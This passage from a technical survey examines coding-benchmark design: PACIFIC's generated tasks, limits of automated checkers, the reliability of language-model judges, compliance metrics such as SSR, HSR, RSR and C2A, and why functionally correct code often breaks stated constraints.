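PACIFIC avoids most disagreements between an instruction's wording and its checker, but it tests something narrower. Dreyfuss and colleagues began with 22 operations on numbers and strings and implemented each in Python, Java and C++. To build a task, their generator picks a starting value and adds random operations one at a time. Each operation must accept the type of value the previous one produces. Some operations lengthen the value and others shorten it, so the generator can steer the result towards a target length. It computes the correct result of every step by running the code.

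For example, a task could start with 4 and apply these operations:

1. Find the next perfect square: 9.
2. Find the next prime number: 11.
3. Replace each digit with the first and last letters of its English name: OEOE.
4. Shift every letter back by one: NDND.

The model must report each step's result between numbered tags, and a parser extracts the results and compares them with the correct ones. In the paper's experiments, the model saw each operation as code rather than as an English description. The code that defines the task also produces the expected answer, so there is no separate description to misread.

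An early mistake can still make later results wrong. If a model gives 13 as the next prime after 9, it will continue with OETE and NDSD. Three of its four results are then wrong, even though it carried out the last two operations correctly.

Dreyfuss and colleagues generated 15 test sets, with 3 to 15 operations per task and target lengths of 3, 5 or 10 (characters for strings, bits for numbers). They tested six models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b got every step right on the largest share of tasks, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet. Scores fell as the number of operations increased, and fell further with longer target lengths. On the hardest set, one model got every step right on 28% of tasks, and almost all the others scored zero.

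A score of 28% over 15 steps corresponds to about 92% accuracy per step, if mistakes are independent. Claude 4 Sonnet was right more than 65% of the time on both easy and hard individual operations, but it completed no task in the hardest set. Converting a number to Roman numerals was among the easiest operations, with about 85% accuracy across the models. Replacing every vowel with "gh" was among the hardest, although it is trivial for a person. Dreyfuss and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the easy conversions.

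The results partly reflect how well models followed the required answer format. Most of gpt-oss-120b's errors came from breaking it, so the parser could reject an answer even if the model had worked out the right values. Qwen3-235B usually kept to the format but gave wrong results, which Dreyfuss and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of step-by-step reasoning. Their prompt may have contributed, since it calls for step-by-step work but forbids any extra output, so a model that can't reason separately from its answer can't write out its steps.

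Qwen3-235B ranked first of the six models for both coding and instruction following on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers, but fourth on PACIFIC. Dreyfuss and colleagues conclude that PACIFIC measures a distinct ability. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited because the comparison covers only six models and there were many format errors. The results are also weak evidence of how coding agents would perform, since agents could run the code instead of tracing it.

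### Constraints that no checker can decide

Some constraints depend on opinion, and Zhong and colleagues list good API design, maintainability and elegant algorithms among those their checkers can't capture. A checker can test only a stand-in for these qualities, such as a limit on the number of branches per function. A model can meet that limit by splitting one clear function into several confusing ones.

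Code either meets or violates some other constraints, but no program can always determine which. One example in MultiCodeIF requires a function to return a non-negative integer. A negative result in testing proves a violation, but no finite number of tests can prove compliance if the possible inputs are unlimited. Reading the code doesn't always settle the question either, because Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no program can decide such questions about behavior correctly for every possible program.

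Limits on running time have the same difficulty. Yang and colleagues give the example of a ban on O(n²) algorithms, whose running time grows with the square of the input size. A checker could look for one loop inside another, but if the inner loop always runs seven times, once per day of the week, the total time grows only in proportion to the input. Conversely, a single loop can take quadratic time if it searches a long list on every pass. Timing the program on larger and larger inputs helps, but the result depends on which inputs the tester chooses.

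MultiCodeIF uses its judge to check return ranges and time complexity. The judge can estimate the answer but is subject to the same theoretical limit. The benchmark uses a rule to check a similar constraint, that a list may contain at most 100 elements. A syntax tree shows how many elements are written between the list's brackets. If the program adds elements in a loop, the final length may depend on the input, and the tree alone can't show it.

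## Checking compliance with a language model as judge

CodeIF and CIFE use a language model to judge every constraint, and MultiCodeIF uses one where it has no checker. The judge receives the task, the constraints and the code, and answers yes or no for each constraint without running the code. New constraints are easy to add because nobody has to write a checker for each one. But a judge can misread code, and measuring how often this happens requires a separate study.

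### The prompt and the verdict

Yan and colleagues used a GPT-4 model from November 2023 as CodeIF's judge. They instructed it to reply with one "Yes" or "No" per constraint and no other text. Verdicts are matched to constraints only by position, so if the judge skips one, later verdicts can be attached to the wrong constraints. The researchers also wrote in the prompt that the code should be neatly organized and easy to read, which could sway verdicts on constraints unrelated to readability.

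For CIFE, Gunnu and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini repeat each constraint, give a brief reason and then return true or false. For the version of `positives` with a conditional expression, an entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "Constraint": "Use no if statements.",
  "Reason": "The code uses a conditional expression, which is not an if statement.",
  "Aligns": true
}
```

The model writes its reason before its verdict so that it can base the verdict on the reason. With a second prompt, GPT-4o-mini rates functional correctness as completely correct, partially correct or wrong.

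### Why suites use judges

Some constraints don't correspond to any single pattern in the code. A dynamic programming solution stores the answers to smaller subproblems, but it might keep them in a table, a dictionary or a cached recursive function. Security constraints are similar, because preventing an injection attack depends on how the program uses each input. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026), a report on vehicle cybersecurity, notes that conventional analysis tools find coding defects and known vulnerability patterns but can't determine whether a program does what the business intended.

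MultiCodeIF assigns 16 of its 27 constraint types to checkers and 11 to GPT-4-Turbo:

| Category | Checker | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Interface specification | Parameter type and signature, return type and cardinality | Parameter range, return range |
| Environment | Language, version, advanced syntax, function calls, libraries | Framework |
| Data structure | Type, size, operations | None |
| Algorithm | None | Type, time complexity, space complexity |
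| Coding style | Naming, indentation, braces, comments | Placement of declarations |
| Code quality | None | Qualities such as readability |
| Scenario | None | Fit with a setting, such as a programming contest |
| Code context | None | Use of the supplied code |
| Exemplar | None | Similarity to an example |

Some of these choices seem to have been made for convenience. For example, a checker tests whether a program uses the pandas library, while the judge decides whether it uses the Flask framework, although the import statements would usually be enough to determine both.

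### How the teams validated their judges

Yan and colleagues had three experts annotate a sample of 150 instances. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none, was 0.87 between GPT-4 and the experts and 0.85 among the experts. Yan and colleagues don't specify whether an instance is one verdict or a whole task, or whether they correlated individual verdicts or total scores. This matters because a judge that scored every task ten points lower than the experts did would still have a perfect correlation with them on total scores.

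Gunnu and colleagues compared the judge with two professional Python developers on a random subset whose size they don't report. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. For compliance, kappa was 0.83 between the judge and the developers and 0.84 between the two developers.

CIFE reports no such comparison for GPT-4o-mini's ratings of functional correctness. Yet 362 of its 1,000 tasks come from BigCodeBench and DS-1000, which have unit tests. The team could have checked many of the ratings by running those tests, after adjusting them wherever a new constraint changes the expected output.

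GPT-4o-mini also rated the quality of the constraints, but the paper's figures for its agreement with human ratings are hard to reconcile. The main text reports 85% agreement, while the appendix gives a kappa of 0.84. The human experts gave most constraints the top score, so chance agreement would be high and kappa should be well below the raw percentage.

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* reports no comparison between MultiCodeIF's judge and human judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 on code quality and 23 points higher on scenario, while the two models were within seven points of each other in the other seven categories. GPT-4-Turbo alone judged compliance in code quality and scenario. Its decisions may reflect a real difference between the models or a bias toward one model's style. Human labels would help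 distinguish these explanations.

### What a single agreement figure hides

Strong models satisfy most constraints, so a judge sees few violations. A high correlation can then hide quite different kinds of error. Suppose that experts examine 1,000 constraints and find that the code satisfies 900 and violates 100. Here are two imaginary judges:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations it passes | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
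| Satisfied constraints it fails | 2 of 900 | 28 of 900 |
| Correlation with the experts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Share of constraints it passes | 91.8% | 87.2% |
| Share of seven-constraint tasks it passes in full | 55% | 38% |

The last row assumes that results for different constraints are independent. The correct figure would be 48%. Kappa is also nearly the same for both judges, at 0.87 for the lenient one and 0.86 for the strict one. To distinguish the judges, a paper has to report errors on satisfied and violated constraints separately, which neither Yan and colleagues nor Gunnu and colleagues do.

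*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports these errors in more detail, though for ordinary text instead of code. Human annotators labeled 653 constraints as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated, and 555 of them were satisfied. A judge that always answered "satisfied" would therefore be right 85.0% of the time. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning was right 77.5% of the time. The judges often labeled partly satisfied constraints as satisfied. Across five runs at a high randomness setting, the commercial models gave inconsistent verdicts on 3% to 15% of constraints.

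In CodeIF, GPT-4 agrees with experts slightly better (0.87) than they agree with one another (0.85), but this may be because of how the experts' answers were combined, which Yan and colleagues don't explain. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that researchers often compare a judge with the median or mean of several human ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but compare people with other individuals. They instead compared each person with the median of the remaining raters. On this fairer basis, the best judges from three earlier software engineering studies fell below the human baseline overall, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

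One of the three studies concerned readability. Nine computer science students had rated 124 pieces of Java code on a five-point scale, and their agreement was only 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If people disagree this much, a judge has no clear right answer to find when checking a constraint such as MultiCodeIF's request for readable code.

### When the same model writes and grades the test

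OpenAI models helped write the constraints in all three suites and then judged the answers. If a model misinterprets a technical term when writing a constraint, it may repeat the mistake when judging answers. Other models from the same family may make the same mistake, and the judge would then accept code from them that a developer would reject.

A judge may also favor code that resembles its own. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi et al., 2025) reports that every judge tested underestimated the correctness of human-written code. Crupi and colleagues suggest that such code looks less natural to a language model. This is evidence of a general bias towards model-written code, but it doesn't show that judges favor code from their own model family.

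The rankings show no obvious favoritism. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 satisfied every constraint on more CodeIF tasks than GPT-4o did, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet narrowly beat GPT-4o on MultiCodeIF's single-constraint tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o took the top two places on CIFE, but Gunnu and colleagues didn't test any Claude or Gemini models. Grading the same answers with another company's model would test for favoritism better, but none of the three papers reports doing this.

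### Judging behavior without running the code

Many constraints concern what a program does, such as how it handles an error or what range of values it returns. A judge has to work this out by reading the code. In Crupi and colleagues' study, the most common reason judges accepted incorrect code was that they missed wrong behavior (37% of cases). In one example, the code didn't check for null values even though the description explicitly asked for it.

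Judges can also reject good code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python programs met their written requirements. On average, the models rejected 41.9% of the programs labeled correct when they gave only a verdict, and 60.7% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. They accepted only 11.5% and 7.9% of the buggy programs, respectively.

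*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) gives a much better picture of current models because it repeated the experiment with six newer ones, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. With the original scoring, the models rejected 14.9% of the supposedly correct programs when giving only a verdict, and 20.3% when also giving an explanation and a fix.

Farrag also found that many labels were wrong. One benchmark's test code defined its checks but never ran them, so any program that loaded counted as correct. Farrag removed unsuitable programs, added Java versions of some tasks and corrected the labels. On this cleaner set, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked for only a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. They wrongly accepted about 1% of buggy programs.

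Running the code helped the judges only slightly. When Farrag showed them what each program returned for the examples in its requirement, wrong rejections fell by 1.5 percentage points. With the corrected labels, the fall was only 0.4 points and could have been chance. The programs were short, however, and because the judges were asked whether the programs worked, the results apply more to constraints on behavior than to constraints on style or algorithm choice.

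### How the question affects the answer

The wording and layout of the prompt can change a judge's accuracy considerably. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, tested this on text instructions by giving judges either one requirement at a time or a whole list. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied and on violated requirements, so a judge that always says yes scores 50%. GPT-4.1 had these results:

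| | Verdict only | Reason, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list in one prompt | 63.4% | 70.4% |
| One requirement per prompt | 75.5% | 82.2% |

CodeIF uses the least accurate of these formats, in which the judge checks the whole list of constraints at once without giving reasons. CIFE also has the whole list checked at once, but with reasons. Their judges are probably more accurate than these percentages, because Pan and colleagues kept only requirements on which several judges had initially disagreed. But the gap between formats is large, and closing it requires a separate request for every constraint.

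The choice of judge also affects the scores. Pan and colleagues had three models grade the same set of responses from Qwen2.5-7B. When the judges checked the whole list of requirements at once without giving reasons, the responses satisfied an average of 55% of their requirements according to GPT-5.1 and 80% according to GPT-4o. When the judges checked each requirement in a separate prompt and gave reasons, their scores ranged from 62% to 74%. By comparison, the three leading models on CodeIF are only about eight points apart on the equivalent score. A single judge may still rank them correctly, but scores from different judges are hardly comparable. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) similarly describes judges' decisions about code as sensitive to the model, the task format and the prompt.

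Asking the judge to explain its verdicts doesn't always help. In Farrag's study, doing so raised the rate of wrong rejections from 10.6% to 14.0%, measured before the final label corrections.

### Where judges do well

The strongest evidence for judges comes from current models answering precise questions. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, compared two judges with a program on 379 mechanical checks, such as whether the agent had called a forbidden tool. One judge agreed with the program on 374 of them and the other on 375. The program also made some mistakes, including misreading spoken postal codes. Judges can also find faults that tests miss. Farrag examined programs that had passed their tests but that at least one judge had rejected, and confirmed 39 new defective ones. A judge had correctly named the defect in 29 of them.

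Judges do worse when they see only part of the evidence. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop software, a hand-coded checker matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model judge matched them on 95. The checker could read the software's exact state, but the judge had only a record of the agent's steps and screenshots. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges of coding agents also struggle to assess instruction following across long logs. A single function is easier to judge in this respect because the judge can see all of it.

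Checkers written by a language model can also be wrong. In *VerifierBench* (2026), checkers written by GPT-6 Astra rejected 545 of 1,566 valid cases.

These newer results don't show whether the published scores of CodeIF, CIFE and MultiCodeIF are reliable, because those scores come from older judges. They also don't directly measure how often a judge misapplies constraints like "use snake_case for variables". Researchers could measure this with little manual work by having MultiCodeIF's judge grade the 16 constraint types that already have checkers. People would then need to examine only the answers on which the judge and the checkers disagree, plus a small sample of the rest.

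## How compliance is scored

After a checker or judge returns a verdict on each constraint, an evaluator combines the verdicts into a score. Benchmark suites do this in several ways, and the choice of method can change which model ranks first.

### Per-constraint and all-constraint rates

Suppose a benchmark has m tasks and task i has n<sub>i</sub> constraints. Let r<sub>i,j</sub> be 1 if the answer to task i satisfies constraint j, and 0 if it doesn't. The per-constraint rate is the average share of constraints satisfied:

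$$\text{per-constraint rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} r_{i,j}$$

The all-constraint rate is the share of tasks on which the answer satisfies every constraint:

$$\text{all-constraint rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} r_{i,j}$$

A single failed constraint makes the product zero, so an answer that satisfies 12 of 13 constraints adds 0.92 to the first sum and nothing to the second. The two rates are equal if every task has only one constraint, as in most of MultiCodeIF.

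Both metrics come from work on ordinary text. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) called them the soft satisfaction rate (SSR) and the hard satisfaction rate (HSR) in *FollowBench*. Two of CodeIF's four metrics are essentially SSR and HSR, though Yan and colleagues describe all four as novel.

FollowBench calculates each rate separately by difficulty level, and all instructions at a level have the same number of constraints. When the number varies, the score can depend on whether an evaluator averages over tasks or pools all the constraints. Suppose a model satisfies both constraints on one task and five of ten on another. The average over tasks is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, but the pooled rate is 7/12, or 0.58. CodeIF, CIFE and OctoBench all average over tasks, so a constraint in a short list has more weight than one in a long list.

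### Dependencies and unbroken runs

CodeIF's other two metrics use the relationships between constraints and their order. The rigorous satisfaction rate (RSR) counts a constraint only if the constraints it depends on also hold:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\left(r_{i,j}\prod_{k\in D_{i,j}} r_{i,k}\right)$$

Here D<sub>i,j</sub> is the set of constraints that constraint j depends on. If the set is empty, the inner product is 1, so the constraint counts as usual.

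The consistent continuity satisfaction rate (CCSR) uses L<sub>i</sub>, the length of the longest unbroken run of satisfied constraints in task i's list:

$$\text{CCSR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{L_i}{n_i}$$

The four metrics differ, for example, on a task that asks for a small stock-keeping program with five constraints, when the model writes a suitable class but names it `Stock` instead of `Inventory`.

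| | Constraint | Verdict | Counts towards RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Variable names use snake_case | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The code has no for loop | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | The code defines a class named `Inventory` | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | The class has a method named `restock` (depends on 3) | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Each function has at most three parameters | 1 | 1 |

The scores for this one task are:

- All-constraint rate: 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0
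- Per-constraint rate: 4/5 = 0.8
- RSR: 3/5 = 0.6
- CCSR: 2/5 = 0.4, because the longest run has two constraints

Whether RSR is fairer than the per-constraint rate depends on the mistake. If other code needs to call `Inventory.restock`, the method is useless under the wrong class name, so it makes sense not to count the method. If the wrong name is a minor slip, RSR counts one mistake as two failures. But RSR depends less on how the judge reads the fourth constraint. A stricter judge might fail that constraint because there is no `Inventory` class, which would lower the per-constraint rate to 0.6 but leave RSR unchanged.

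The argument for accounting for dependencies predates CodeIF. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) introduced ComplexBench, a benchmark for text instructions, and argued that plain averages can be biased because they ignore how constraints depend on one another. One of their example instructions asks for a painting to be described in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), which uses ComplexBench to study reasoning models, explains that when a constraint fails, every constraint that depends on it automatically fails too.

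CodeIF's formula is slightly weaker because it uses the original verdicts. Suppose a sixth constraint concerned the parameters of `restock` and depended only on the fourth. If satisfied, it would count towards RSR even though the fourth doesn't, because the fourth's original verdict is 1. RSR also relies on the dependency labels, which a language model produced.

A more basic problem is that CCSR depends on the order in which the constraints are listed. The same program would score 0.8 instead of 0.4 if the failed constraint came last (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), and 0.6 if it came second or fourth.

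Yan and colleagues intended CCSR to measure how consistently a model follows sequential instructions. But models receive all of a CodeIF task's constraints at once, and the lists started as randomly generated sets of templates, so the order means little. Over 1,200 tasks, the effect of order should largely average out, so the score mostly reflects how many constraints the model failed.

Counting consecutive passes is more informative when the order is part of the test. FollowBench's third metric counts how many of its cumulative difficulty levels a model passes in a row, starting from the first. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 averaged about three levels.

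### How the metric can decide the winner

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 were the two strongest models on CodeIF, but which of them came first depends on the metric:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| All-constraint rate | 0.444 | 0.414 |
| Per-constraint rate | 0.727 | 0.821 |
| RSR | 0.692 | 0.764 |
| CCSR | 0.652 | 0.712 |

Claude led on the all-constraint rate but ranked fifth of the 15 models in the main results on the per-constraint rate, behind GPT-4o, an experimental Gemini model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-V3.

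The explanation lies in the tasks on which each model missed at least one constraint. Every fully compliant answer contributes 1 to the per-constraint rate, so the average share of constraints satisfied on the remaining tasks is

$$\frac{\text{per-constraint rate} - \text{all-constraint rate}}{1 - \text{all-constraint rate}}$$

On tasks where it missed at least one constraint, Claude met 0.283/0.556, or 51%, of the constraints, and DeepSeek-V3 met 0.407/0.586, or 69%. With about 13 constraints per task, Claude missed roughly six on average and DeepSeek-V3 roughly four. Claude's failures were concentrated in fewer tasks, while DeepSeek-V3 more often narrowly failed.

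Claude may have scored 51% because it missed about half the constraints on most of these tasks. Or it may have done as well as DeepSeek-V3 on about three-quarters of the tasks and failed every constraint on the rest, for example because an answer contained no usable code. These problems would need different fixes. The averages don't show which one occurred, but a chart of how many constraints each answer satisfied would.

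Claude's lead is also less certain than DeepSeek-V3's. Its lead of three percentage points is about 36 tasks out of 1,200. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about two points, so chance could explain the lead. On the 600 hard tasks, the models scored 0.362 and 0.359, a difference of about two tasks. DeepSeek-V3's lead of 9.4 points on the per-constraint rate is too large for chance to explain.

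Newer models show the same kind of reversal. In tests for MTAC-IFBench, Wen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied every constraint on 11.1% of turns and Claude Opus 4.6 on 8.7%, but Claude's per-constraint rate was higher, at 78.6% compared with 71.0%. The timing of the failures matters here because Gemini had more perfect turns early in the conversation, but its compliance then fell much further than Claude's.

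### Scores that include functional correctness

None of the metrics so far depends on whether the program works. Zhong and colleagues measure the effect of constraints on functional correctness in SWE-IF with functional regression:

$$FR_k = \frac{S_0 - S_k}{S_0}$$

S<sub>0</sub> is the model's score on the original tasks, usually pass@1, and S<sub>k</sub> is its score on the same tasks with k constraints added. The regression is the drop from S<sub>0</sub> to S<sub>k</sub> as a percentage of S<sub>0</sub>. A fall in pass@1 from 50% to 45% is a regression of 10%, while a fall from 80% to 75% is a regression of 6.25%, so the same loss in percentage points counts as a larger regression for a weaker model. The regression is negative if pass@1 rises, which happened with Claude 4 Opus on the BigCodeBench tasks when it received all the constraints in one prompt.

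Functional regression measures the net change in the number of tasks solved. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without constraints, and with constraints it fails eight of those but solves six others. The regression is only 4%, although the outcome changed on 14 tasks. The metric also doesn't measure compliance, so a model that ignored every constraint could have a regression of zero.

A joint score gives credit only for answers that are both correct and fully compliant. Gunnu and colleagues call theirs the C2A score, short for code correctness and constraint adherence:

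$$\text{C2A} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(c_i\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} r_{i,j}\right)$$

Here c<sub>i</sub> is 1 only if the judge rates the program completely correct. Models with almost the same compliance can have different C2A scores. In CIFE, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B differ by at most 0.002 on each compliance rate but by 0.072 on C2A.

Gunnu and colleagues describe C2A as the first metric to combine correctness and compliance, but CodeIF-Bench, which came out nine months earlier, already combined them in practice by requiring an answer to pass both the original tests and the new ones. Wang and colleagues report the result as pass@1 and treat it as a measure of instruction following, which can mislead readers. GPT-4o passed only 61.4% of the standalone function tasks with no added requirement, so its 47.3% pass rate with one added requirement doesn't mean it ignored that requirement in the other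 52.7% of cases.

Calculating a joint score, the share of answers that are both correct and compliant, requires the results for each problem. Separate averages for correctness and compliance give only a range. If 60% of a model's answers are correct and 60% are compliant, its joint score could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Yang and colleagues report 38.5% correctness and 22.6% compliance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on IFEvalCode's English questions, so its joint score could be anywhere from 0% to 22.6%.

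Zhong and colleagues also combine the two measures in a weighted average:

$$\alpha \cdot \text{IF} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{Func}$$

One combined score is a weighted average of IF, the model's compliance rate with one added constraint, and Func, its pass@1 on the original tasks. The weight α, between 0 and 1, was varied to find the mix that best matched users' votes on models' code. Unlike a joint score, this average isn't the share of answers that succeed. With equal weights, a model with 80% compliance and 40% correctness gets the same score as one with 60% on both.

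### Scores after repair

MultiCodeIF also measures whether a model can correct its mistakes. If an answer violates a constraint, the model receives its previous code and a list of the violated constraints, and tries again. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* defines IFRepair@k as the all-constraint rate after k rounds of repair:

$$\text{IFRepair@}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} r_{i,j}^{(k)}$$

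The verdicts r<sup>(k)</sup> are for the model's answer after round k, and round 0 is its first attempt. The gain from round k is IFRepair@k minus IFRepair@(k − 1). This k differs from the k in pass@k, which counts separate samples generated without feedback.

Because only failing answers go back for repair, the score can't fall. Some of any increase could come from luck, since a model that ignored the feedback might still comply on a later attempt. Comparing the score with one from the same number of retries without feedback would show how much the feedback helps.

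Repeated checking also makes wrong passes more serious, because an answer that wrongly passes leaves the loop, while one that wrongly fails gets another chance. Suppose a model never complies, and the check wrongly passes 5% of violations. If the errors are independent, the model has a 23% chance of passing within five checks (the first attempt and four repairs). A judge that is accurate enough for a single attempt may therefore make repair look more successful than it is.

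### The same letters for different metrics

The abbreviation CSR can refer to either of the two main rates. *CFBench* (2024), a benchmark for ordinary text, uses it for the per-constraint rate, which it calls "constraint satisfaction rate". Yan and colleagues use it in CodeIF for the all-constraint rate, which they call "completely satisfaction rate". Gunnu and colleagues also use it for the all-constraint rate, but call that rate "constraint satisfaction rate". *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study with six constraints, uses CSR for the per-constraint rate.

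| Suite | Per-constraint rate | All-constraint rate |
|---|---|---|
| FollowBench | SSR | HSR |
| CFBench | **CSR** | ISR |
| CodeIF | SSR | **CSR** |
| CIFE | SSR | **CSR** |
| MultiCodeIF | SSR | HSR |
| IFEvalCode | Not reported | Instr. |
| SWE-IF | Instruction-level IF | Task-level IF |
| OctoBench | **CSR** | ISR |
| MTAC-IFBench | **CSR** | C-ISR |

Mixing these up can lead to large errors. GLM-5.2 has a CSR of 80.4% on MTAC-IFBench, which looks far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's CSR of 44.4% on CodeIF. But GLM-5.2's all-constraint rate is only 12.7%, and even that figure isn't directly comparable with CodeIF's, because Wen and colleagues calculate it for each turn of a conversation. For the finished project, they use three other metrics: whether it runs, the share of required functions that work, and whether all of them work.

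Two suites can also use the same formula but count different constraints. OctoBench leaves out conditional rules that never applied, such as a rule about creating files when the agent created none, while SWE-IF's linter checks count such rules as satisfied. If a task has ten rules, eight of which apply, and the agent follows six of those eight, its per-constraint rate is 75% under OctoBench's method and 80% under SWE-IF's. OctoBench's method gives no credit for rules that never applied, but it may score two agents on different sets of rules for the same task.

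### Which metric to use

The joint score is the most relevant for code that will be used without further editing, because either a bug or a violation could make the answer unacceptable. The per-constraint rate is more useful if a developer will review and fix the code. One violation among 13 constraints usually takes less work to fix than six, but the all-constraint rate counts both as complete failures. IFRepair@k suits a system that automatically checks code and sends it back to the model.

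Researchers need the per-constraint rate for each type to find out which kinds of constraint a model breaks. The all-constraint rate doesn't show which constraint caused a failure, and it is hard to compare between suites because it tends to fall as the number of constraints grows. RSR is worth reporting for constraints on classes and interfaces, where one missing element can make others meaningless. Functional regression measures how much correctness a model loses when it receives constraints, and should be reported with a compliance rate.

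All these compliance metrics treat the constraints in a task as equally important. In CIFE, for example, failing to mask a password and failing to round a number to two decimal places each count as one violation. CFBench has a metric that separates primary requirements from secondary ones. If an answer meets all the primary requirements, its score is 0.5 + 0.5A, where A is its average score on the secondary ones. The threshold for success is 0.8, so the answer must also score above 0.6 on the secondary requirements. CFBench bases this threshold on feedback about how many violations users tolerate. A similar metric for code could require full compliance on security while allowing an occasional lapse in style, but someone would first have to decide which constraints are primary for each task.

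## Why working code and compliant code come apart

On IFEvalCode, the stronger models write working code more often than they satisfy the constraints. The table gives some of the averages Yang and colleagues report for the English questions.

| Model | Functionally correct | All constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8% | 23.0% |
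| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 15.4% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 6.2% | 12.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at following specifications than at writing correct code, but the figures don't support this. The two columns come from different tests, and nobody has shown that those tests are equally hard.

### Why the two scores can't be compared directly

GPT-4.1 wrote correct code for 40% of the Shell questions and satisfied the constraints on 52%, while for Python the figures were 50.5% and 31.4%. All eight closed models in the results scored higher on compliance than on correctness for Shell. Perhaps models are better at following constraints than at writing correct code in Shell, and the opposite in Python, but it is at least as likely that the Shell questions have easier constraints or harder unit tests.

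Compliance also depends on the number of constraints. In SWE-IF, Claude 4 Opus solved 51% of the original BigCodeBench tasks. It complied on 89% of them when Zhong and colleagues added one constraint and on 47% when they added five. The model therefore appears better at complying than at coding with one constraint, but slightly worse with five.

Qwen3-32B can answer with or without reasoning first. On the Chinese version of IFEvalCode, reasoning raised its correctness from 27.3% to 33.1% but cut its compliance from 23.7% to 5.7%. A difference in difficulty between the correctness and compliance tests can't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions, because the questions stayed the same. The cause could still be technical. For example, the check functions might have mistaken part of the reasoning for code. The effect was also much weaker in English, where reasoning lowered the compliance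 of the largest Qwen3 model from 19.3% to 14.8% and left its correctness almost unchanged.

### Answers that pass one test and fail the other

Counting the answers that pass both tests shows directly whether success on one goes with success on the other, even if the tests differ in difficulty. In CIFE, GPT-4o satisfied every constraint on 65.6% of tasks, but only 47.9% of all its answers were both fully compliant and completely correct. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 63.8% and 31.0%. About a quarter of GPT-4o's fully compliant answers were not completely correct, compared with half of Qwen3-8B's and one in seven of o3-mini's.

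These figures rely on GPT-4o-mini to judge both correctness and compliance, so a misreading of the code could affect both verdicts. The correctness verdict depended on whether the code "correctly follows the provided instruction", and Gunnu and colleagues had merged the constraints into the instruction that models received. If the judge received that merged version too, a violation should usually have counted against correctness as well. CIFE can therefore show that compliant code often has other faults, but it is a poor test of how often correct code breaks constraints.

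Yang and colleagues used Venn diagrams to compare which IFEvalCode questions had correct answers and which had compliant answers in English and Chinese. Across the two languages, the questions with correct answers overlapped heavily, while those with compliant answers overlapped only modestly. This suggests that compliance depends more on how a question is worded than correctness does, although small differences in the translated constraints could have the same effect.

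The more recent *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on correct code that breaks constraints. It gave coding agents 303 bugs to fix in 75 Python repositories. Each task has one constraint, adapted from a real code review, and separate tests for the fix and the constraint. In one task, a function silently accepts data types it doesn't support. The fix is to make it raise an error, and the constraint is that the error message must name the unsupported type. A repair that raises an error without naming the type passes the functional test but fails the constraint test.

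Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, and 221 of these (34%) violated the constraint. GPT-5.5 did best, with violations in 67 of its 227 working repairs. These rates don't estimate how often agents break constraints in ordinary work, because He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural repair could fix the bug and still violate the constraint. But they show that functional tests miss many violations, even by recent models.

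A similar pattern appears outside programming. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every other check but violated an instruction. *MultiVerse* added instructions to tasks that a reference model could solve without them, so this figure also depends on its task design.

### The same task with and without constraints

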